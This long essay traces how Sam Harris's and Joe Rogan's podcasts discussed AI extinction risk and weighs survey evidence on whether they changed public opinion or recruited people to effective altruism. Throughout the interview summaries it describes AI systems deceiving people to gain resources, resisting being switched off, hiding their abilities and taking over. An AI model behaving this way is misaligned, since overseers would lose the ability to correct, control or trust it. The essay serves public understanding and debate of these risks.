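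The analogy with evolution is the best argument in the three interviews for expecting a machine's goals to go astray, but it relies on a single case. Natural selection couldn't inspect brains, anticipate contraception or start again, whereas AI developers can to some extent inspect a system, anticipate problems and restart its training. They can also train it on what people have written about right and wrong. Whether this is enough depends on whether their corrections change a system's goals or only its behaviour during testing.

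Yudkowsky thought a strange goal would do more than keep a machine harmlessly busy, because very different goals lead to many of the same intermediate steps. He called this *instrumental convergence*. A machine that wants to put out the stars needs to use energy efficiently, and so does one that wants to keep them burning. Someone who found superconductors inside a huge alien mechanism could therefore guess that an intelligent mind had designed it, without knowing its purpose. Staying switched on is another shared subgoal, as Russell's coffee robot illustrates, and so is deception. A conman doesn't have to enjoy lying to see that people hand over their money when they believe him. Similarly, a machine that understood people would see that they give more resources to machines that seem nice.

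The argument works best for open-ended goals. A machine that needed only a 99% chance of delivering two strawberries by Friday would have little use for the energy of a star. Yudkowsky expected a machine given this task to push the probability as close to 1 as possible, perhaps by building giant fortresses around the strawberries. It would do this only if the last fraction of a percent mattered to its goal, which the thesis about goals and intelligence does not require.

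Yudkowsky also thought that people could not contain a system much cleverer than themselves. Harris had a more mundane worry, that companies would be too tempted to make money from their best systems to isolate them in the first place. Yudkowsky was uneasy about the feeling that an AI without an internet connection could not compete, but he believed that the sensible people at the labs knew better, and Harris turned out to be closer to the truth.

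### The race and the clock

Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible, and said it might not even be complicated with a textbook from 60 years in the future. He feared that a safe system would take perhaps two years longer to build than a sloppy one, and that the sloppy one would kill everyone before the safe one was ready. In a race, each developer does a little less safety work because this seems to lower the odds of a safe outcome only slightly, and its rivals then cut some more to keep up. Ten such cuts, each reducing the chance of a safe outcome by a tenth, would together leave about 35% of the original chance.

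Harris and Yudkowsky discussed why decent people get stuck in such systems. Harris compared this to a maximum-security prison, where even an inmate who hates racism has to join a gang of his own race or face everyone alone. He wondered whether AI might be easier, since perhaps only 10,000 people would have to change their behaviour. But Yudkowsky called the arms race the "little big problem". The "big big problem", he said, was that nobody knew how to build a safe system, so even a careful lab with no rivals would be in trouble.

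He did have a plan for the race to build general AI. He proposed that the first people to succeed give their AI one narrow task, which was to put off switches in the chips that AI runs on and shut down anyone who seemed to be building something too powerful. This would give one developer's machine a veto over the world's computing. Harris did not challenge the plan and asked what might persuade listeners who still felt no alarm.

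Yudkowsky's urgency came from his belief that general AI could become overwhelmingly powerful in a year or less. His main example was AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, which took less than a day to teach itself Go and surpass everything humans had learned about the game. It had done so without redesigning itself, and he now thought an AI might become dangerous with much less self-improvement than he had assumed ten years earlier. That would make the outcome behind the second door in Harris's talk easier to reach. But AlphaZero could easily practise by playing itself millions of times because Go has exact rules, and that kind of practice isn't possible in science or politics.

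Harris asked how fringe the idea of such a fast takeoff was, and what its best-known opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, would say. Yudkowsky summarised Hanson's case in one sentence, saying that these systems are still immature and narrow and that things will change when they become general. Yudkowsky had asked Hanson what would change his mind "short of the world actually ending". Harris did not pursue the point because Hanson was due on the podcast within weeks.

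Yudkowsky also had an explanation for the puzzle that opened the TED talk, of why people don't feel afraid. In a well-known experiment, smoke came under the door of a room with three people in it, and somebody reacted only about a third of the time, because each person saw the others trying to look calm. A fire alarm lets everyone leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky predicted that no event would ever do this for AI. He didn't trust experts to sense when it was close, either. One of the Wright brothers had put powered flight 50 years away two years before they achieved it, and the physicist Enrico Fermi made the same mistake about the nuclear chain reaction. (Experts have surely also said "50 years" about things that took 50 years or never came, but those stories are less memorable.)

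### Bostrom and the black ball

Harris's interview with Bostrom, *Will We Destroy the Future?* (Making Sense, 18 March 2019), was about existential risk in general, and AI was not among its advertised topics. It discussed why extinction deserves special attention, which the other two interviews had mostly taken for granted.

The usual starting point is the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the second war kills 80 million more than the first. Parfit nevertheless thought that this difference was much greater than the difference between the first war and peace, because only the second war prevents all future generations. In his academic work, Bostrom calculated that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, each for about a century, there would be 10¹⁶ lives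 to come. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average.

Markets won't pay to reduce existential risk, because most of the people who would benefit don't exist yet. Some philosophers also doubt that reducing it is worth so much, since someone who never exists misses nothing. Harris and Bostrom discussed the idea that preventing misery matters more than creating happiness. If it does, an empty future might not be such a terrible loss.

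The case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on settling how much future generations matter. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 80 million deaths on average, which would justify a great deal of effort. Counting future generations changes the conclusion only when the risk is tiny or extremely expensive to reduce.

The other main idea was Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". In a TED interview from the same year, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed blessings). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If each draw had a 1% chance of being black, a hundred draws would have a 63% chance of producing at least one black ball. Nobody knows the real odds, and they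 change as people invent defences.

Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. It turned out to need rare materials and a large industrial effort, but nobody knew this in advance. He argues that if anyone could have made one by heating sand in a microwave oven, somebody among billions of people would have done it.

The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world in which states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that someone will always want to cause harm. The first two conditions suggest much closer surveillance and much stronger global government as remedies. Harris and Bostrom discussed the possible need for "turnkey totalitarianism", in which governments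 would build a total surveillance system in advance and switch it on only in an emergency.

The remedy is itself an existential risk by Bostrom's standards, since it could lead to a world tyranny that nobody could remove. Someone would have to control the remedy, and the same is true of Yudkowsky's switches in the chips.

### The debate with Andreessen

ChatGPT made AI a regular subject on the podcast. Russell returned in early 2023 alongside the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Making Sense introduced as well known for challenging contemporary AI. On 28 June, in *Debating the Future of AI* (2023), Harris spoke with Marc Andreessen, a leading Silicon Valley venture capitalist and co-creator of the Mosaic web browser, who rejected the worry about existential risk entirely. Three weeks earlier, Andreessen had published an essay arguing that AI would save the world.

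Harris and Andreessen both regarded intelligence as the source of most of what is good in human life, which was also why Harris had told his TED audience that nobody would stop developing AI. Andreessen concluded that more intelligence would improve nearly everything, from medicine to the conduct of wars, and that delay would therefore cost lives. Like Pinker, he began his case against the extinction argument with evolution. Natural selection gave living things their urge to survive, he argued, whereas AI is code that people write, own and control, so it is a category error to suppose that it will want to kill us. He also complained that believers in the danger could not name a test that would prove them wrong. He thought regulation would protect big companies from competition and might hand the lead to China.

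Harris argued that a machine could resist being switched off even without an evolved will to survive, because, like Russell's coffee robot, it couldn't finish its task if it were off. Ownership didn't reassure him either, since owners might not be able to control a machine smarter than they are.

Andreessen's complaint about testing is harder to dismiss. As Yudkowsky's question to Hanson shows, a sceptic can check little of a theory whose only decisive test is the end of the world. Researchers can test its smaller predictions, for instance that capable systems will sometimes deceive people when this helps them reach a goal, but the results don't show how a far more powerful system would behave.

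Since 2016, optimists had also gained an argument from language models. A chatbot trained on a vast amount of human writing usually understands a vague request and doesn't take it as literally as Midas's wish was taken. This weakens the simplest version of Russell's story, but it does less to weaken Yudkowsky's, which concerns what a system is motivated to do.

### Harris's view now

Bostrom returned to Making Sense on 30 September 2024, in the episode *AI Utopia*, to discuss a more hopeful question, what people would do in a "solved world" where machines did all the work. He and Harris discussed two ways of failing to reach that world, by not aligning AI and by not making progress at all. Harris had always believed that giving up on AI would also be a disaster, so he was never simply an opponent of the technology.

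Yudkowsky returned with Nate Soares on 16 September 2025 to discuss their new book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Making Sense's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), they explained why they believed superintelligent AI would necessarily end humanity. Yudkowsky had sounded less certain in 2018, when he assigned "a bunch of probability, maybe not certainty" to a rapid takeoff, but his reasoning had changed less than his tone. He and Soares compared making an AI to growing an organism, since nobody writes each line knowing what it means. In the quotations published by Making Sense, Soares argued that it was too early to "bicker" over where to point a superintelligence, because nobody was close to being able to point one reliably. The agenda now included deception by existing language models, whereas the first interview had treated deception as a thought experiment.

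The 2026 episodes were more political. Harris talked to the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill and, in April, to Tristan Harris (no relation), a former Google employee who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. In its notes on the second conversation, The Singju Post (2026) picked out a parallel with *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that frightened a huge American audience all at once, much like Yudkowsky's fire alarm. They also discussed a new documentary about AI. Another topic was the "intelligence curse", named after the way oil wealth can free a government from depending on its citizens. If machines did most of the work, governments and companies would have less reason to care what ordinary people wanted.

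Sam Harris has kept the core of his 2016 argument. When the host of The Diary Of A CEO asked him in 2023 whether he had become more optimistic, he answered "I can't say I'm optimistic", according to The Singju Post's transcript. He distinguished the harm people could do with powerful AI from the danger of losing control of a superhuman system, and he still worried about both.

Harris now gives more attention to institutions. His TED talk had touched on mass unemployment, but in 2026 he devoted whole episodes to it, including a Making Sense conversation with the investor Vinod Khosla about a trillion-dollar plan to redistribute the gains from AI. In another episode, he said that society seemed "totally incapable of absorbing" even a perfect success. He was also dismayed that half the country might learn about "the rise of the machines" from the right-wing broadcaster Tucker Carlson. In 2018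 he had asked Yudkowsky whether perhaps 10,000 people would have to coordinate, and in 2026 he and Tristan Harris discussed whether the United States and China could coordinate.

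## How many people did the scene reach, and did it change their minds?

Tens of millions of people have probably heard someone in or around the IDW talk about the dangers of AI, most of them on Joe Rogan's podcast. There is much less evidence that this changed their minds. Harris's podcast brought a measurable number of people into effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and counts AI risk among its main causes, but most seem to have come through his interviews about charity. In late 2022, six years after his TED talk, only about 7% of Americans in a small survey named AI as one of the three likeliest causes of human extinction.

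### The audience

By May 2024, Harris's talk had 6,197,515 views on TED's website. TED also posted it on YouTube on 19 October 2016, where it had 3.7 million views by some later date. The two counts add up to almost 10 million, but they may overlap, and they include people who watched more than once and surely others who stopped after a minute.

Rogan's biggest AI episode, Elon Musk's first appearance on The Joe Rogan Experience on 7 September 2018, drew a far larger audience. Podcastpedia's *JRE #1169* puts the video at about 69 million YouTube views, eleven times the figure on TED's site, though Podcastpedia is a weak source for an exact number. Pulse Uganda's *Techpreneur muses about life over whiskey and weed* reports a live audience of nearly 90,000.

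Few of those viewers probably came for the discussion of AI. The episode made world news because Musk smoked cannabis on camera, and according to The Singju Post's summary, the conversation also covered flamethrowers, traffic tunnels and Mars. Musk said that he had tried for years to get people to slow down and regulate AI, and had even spoken to Barack Obama, but "nobody listened". He thought the result could be terrible or great, and was sure only that "we will not control it". According to TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018), Rogan wondered what would stop the machines from asking why they should keep a "dumb, finite form alive", and got no answer. Harris's argument depended on that question, so Musk's listeners heard a famous engineer's warning without much of the reasoning behind it.

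### What Rogan concluded

Nick Bostrom lists his first appearance on Rogan's show, in 2019, on *The Simulation Argument*, his website about the idea that we may be living in a computer simulation. That episode was not about AI risk. His second visit, on 14 July 2026, was much closer to the subject of his book. Shortform's *#2525* lists the timeline for superintelligence, the alignment problem, and the choice between rushing ahead to solve the world's problems and slowing down for safety.

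In between, Rogan heard several versions of the danger. Musk returned in late 2023 and said a good outcome was most likely, but warned against an AI that was "accidentally anti-human", as Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* reported. In early 2025 Musk worried that an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" might execute people for misgendering someone, which tied the subject to the scene's old quarrel with political correctness. Rogan was more hopeful. EssentiallySports' *Joe Rogan Fails to Sense the Irony With Elon Musk* quotes him asking whether a "completely reasonable and logical" machine might figure out how to fix government and the distribution of wealth.

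That June, Rogan spent about twelve minutes of an episode on AI safety. *Joe Rogan on AI Safety*, a listener's post (Michael_2358, 2025), describes him as "astonished and appalled" that a bill before Congress would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The listener was surprised that Rogan did not connect this with Donald Trump's venture capital backers, such as Marc Andreessen.

The bleakest guest was Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who appeared on 3 July 2025. Rogan began by saying he had heard from people in the industry that AI would make life easier and cheaper. Yampolskiy replied that the same people privately and publicly put the chance of human extinction at 20 to 30%. Rogan called this "pretty high" and pointed out that Yampolskiy's own figure was 99.9%. Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan's Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI*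 also quotes Rogan as saying that if he were an AI, he would hide his abilities. Yampolskiy declined to guess how a superintelligence would kill us, because it would think of something that we couldn't. He compared us to squirrels, which could not learn to control humans however many acorns they had.

Ten months later, Rogan hosted Marc Andreessen, who took the opposing view that the long-term effects of AI would be overwhelmingly positive (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*).

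Rogan has not really chosen between them. In September 2026 he told the physicist Carlo Rovelli of his "crazy hope" that humans would hand government work to AI, including decisions about war, because humans had done so badly at it. In the same conversation he called an AI takeover horrifying (Scribner, 2026, *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars*). Later that month he told the comedian Sam Morril "I think we're in trouble". He said people were shrugging off AI systems that broke into websites, and asked what would happen when they took over the power grid. *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI* (West, 2026) has the longer quotation, which mentions *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Rogan clearly takes the danger seriously, but he also hopes that a machine with that much power would govern better than we do, and Harris's argument was that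 nobody should count on this.

### Recruits to effective altruism

View counts don't show what people did afterwards. The best evidence on that comes from EA, because the research organisation Rethink Priorities regularly surveys people in the movement and asks where they first heard of it.

*EA Survey 2020* (Moss, Schmiess and Reinstein) received 1,912 answers to the question of where people first heard of effective altruism (EA). Among people who got involved in 2020, 15.2% first heard of it on a podcast, compared with 17.1% through personal contacts and 16.5% through the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Of the podcast recruits who explained their answer in a comment, 59% named Sam Harris. If the same share applies to all podcast recruits from 2020, roughly 9% of that year's newcomers (0.152 × 0.59) may have first heard of EA through Harris.

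This is only an estimate, because it applies a percentage of comments to people who may not have commented. If half of the podcast recruits left no comment and none of those had come through Harris, the true figure would be below 5%. The 59% may also describe podcast recruits from every year, not only 2020. That year was unusual because Harris interviewed William MacAskill, a co-founder of EA, for a second time and publicly signed the Giving What We Can pledge to give at least a tenth of his income to effective charities. Podcasts account for about 7% of first contacts among all respondents, so Harris's share of the whole movement was probably nearer 4%, or about 80 people in the survey.

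Comparing the 2019 and 2020 surveys, Moss saw signs that podcast recruits from about 2014 to 2017 had dropped out faster than people who joined through someone they knew. Podcast recruits were also less engaged on average, though this may be because many were new. In 2022, Harris accounted for 62.6% of all podcast mentions, and 79 of the 145 people who had come through him counted as more engaged. They were mostly young men, with a median age of 28.

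Audience size was a poor guide to recruitment. MacAskill promoted his book *Doing Good Better* on both Harris's podcast and Rogan's, so their audiences can be roughly compared. In the 2019 survey, 115 people added comments about the podcast that had introduced them to EA. About 68 of them (59%) mentioned Harris, and three or four (3%) mentioned Rogan. Harris's listeners were presumably already more open to a philosopher's advice on charity.

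But that was advice on charity. MacAskill's book was about choosing causes and careers, and 63% of the same comments mentioned him by name. One of the survey's authors went through the 2018 comments and saw at least one mention of Harris's episode with Peter Singer, a philosopher famous for his arguments about poverty and animals, but no explicit mention of the Yudkowsky episode. The Yudkowsky episode may still have recruited people, since it had come out only that February and many people had simply written "Sam Harris". Some of those who arrived through charity may also have gone on to work on AI, which wouldn't show up in answers to a question about first contact.

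Harris's influence looks even smaller in a survey of people closer to the subject. In 2020 Open Phil, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, surveyed a little over 200 people who were working, or might work, on longtermist priorities, meaning problems such as existential risk that matter most for the distant future. Only about 2% of them, or four or five people, had come to EA or related ideas through a podcast. Open Phil attributes this to having few recent recruits in its sample. The median respondent had first met these ideas in 2015, before Harris's TED talk. The 2% figure is compatible with Rethink Priorities' survey, in which only 3% of those who joined before 2017 had come through podcasts. Harris arrived too late to recruit most of the people who were already working on AI risk by 2020.

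Those people had more often come through friends or LessWrong. Others credited Wait But Why, a popular blog with a long post about superintelligence that drew on Bostrom's work. To Open Phil's surprise, more people named a class at school or university than named Bostrom.

### Can a short talk persuade people?

Most people who watched Harris's talk never joined anything, and nobody seems to have tested how it affected their opinions. In December 2022 and April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of such risks, tested how 14 other articles and videos affected opinions. These included a YouTube video of Musk's warnings, a CNN interview with Stuart Russell and an essay in Time by Yudkowsky, but nothing featuring Harris and no full-length podcasts.

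Participants listed the most likely causes of human extinction, then read or watched one item and answered again. In the April round, with 50 people per item, the share who newly mentioned AI or moved it up their list ranged from about 30% for two Fox News items to 52% for an Economist item. Yudkowsky's essay raised people's estimates of the danger the most, by an average of 11 percentage points. Items from outlets that people trusted generally changed their views more, so a podcaster whose audience has listened to him for years might have an advantage.

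These estimates of the effect are probably too high, though. Anyone who has just read that AI could wipe out humanity is likely to think of AI when a researcher asks about extinction a few minutes later. The tests had no comparison group that read about something else, and they measured only the immediate effect.

The nearest recent comparison with Harris's talk is an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, a minute less than Harris, on the case that advanced AI could cause extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the before-and-after answers of 89 of the about 180 people who attended.

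The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from broad bands, so the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority started at 93%, so it had little room to rise, and reached 96%.

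People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average gain of 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. If any of the Harvard results apply to Harris, this one probably does, since many of the people who clicked on a TED talk in 2016 would have been new to the argument.

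The study's other findings don't generalise well to other audiences. The people at the event had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and were already alarmed. AI experts who were asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, both below the range that Yampolskiy gave Rogan for the industry's leaders. Soares was both the speaker and one of the study's two authors, there was no control group, and his talk took up only about a fifth of the event. Nobody knows whether the newcomers still held their new opinions a month later.

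Persuading people also doesn't necessarily get them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, and existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them.

### What Americans name without prompting

If the scene had persuaded the public on a large scale, the effect should appear in surveys. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware of AI existential risk if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they only write "technology". Each round surveyed roughly 300 people from an online panel. The Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* dates from December 2025, and its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* is more recent.

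| Survey | Named AI | Events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | (First survey, just after the launch of ChatGPT) |
| April 2023 | 12% | ChatGPT spreads; an open letter calls for a six-month pause in AI development |
| April 2024 | 15% | AI company heads sign a statement on extinction; Harris debates Andreessen; Musk returns to Rogan |
| December 2025 | 24% | Yampolskiy appears on Rogan; Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book |
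| By late August 2026 | 34% | AI advances quickly and some systems misbehave; Bostrom returns to Rogan |

In December 2022, six years after Harris's talk went online and four years after Musk's first conversation with Rogan, 93% of participants did not put AI among their top three causes of extinction. Harris and Rogan may have influenced some people, but they had not made AI one of the first causes that most Americans thought of.

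The 7% figure doesn't rule out that the scene had some effect. If the sample were representative, 7% would be about 18 million adults, more than the number who ever watched Harris's talk. No survey was done before 2016, so the share might have been 6% or 1% without him. Readers of the results also objected that someone may know the argument well and still think that nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are more likely causes of extinction. The Observatory's researcher agreed, but doubted that this made much difference, because few people have three other extinction worries in mind. He considered neither the 24% nor the 34% very meaningful by itself, and put more weight on the trend.

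Direct questions produce much higher numbers. Monmouth University's pollsters found that 44% of Americans saw AI as a possible threat to human existence in 2015 and 55% in early 2023. So even before Harris gave his talk, many people would have agreed with the idea if asked.

### The rival causes

Like Harris's talk, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Musk's early warnings do not easily explain the later rise, because all of them had been public for years while the unprompted figure was still low. Their effects are also hard to separate, since Harris took up ideas that Bostrom had helped to make known, and Musk was famous long before Rogan interviewed him.

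ChatGPT is a more likely cause of the rise in early 2023. The Observatory suggested that news coverage of ChatGPT was responsible, and at least 80% of participants in each April survey had heard of it. But the open letter calling for a pause had come out that March, and two of the items in the Observatory's April test were television interviews about pausing AI, so the results can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the campaign that followed it.

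The other famous appeal of 2023, a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety in May, had less visible effect. It put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In a YouGov poll that July, 70% of American voters agreed with it. But the share who named AI unprompted rose only from 12% to 15% over the following year, and a three-point difference could easily be chance with samples of this size.

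The jump from 24% to 34% in 2026 is harder to explain by chance. The Observatory's researcher guessed that the causes were faster progress in AI and what he called "the rogue AI summer", with the media attention it received. Rogan's audience is large enough that his guests could have contributed too, but the survey did not ask people where they got the idea.

By September, Rogan was responding to the news as well as making it. On 15 September, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the previous week. West's report that Rogan had told Morril we were in trouble appeared two weeks later, after a former employee of both Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".
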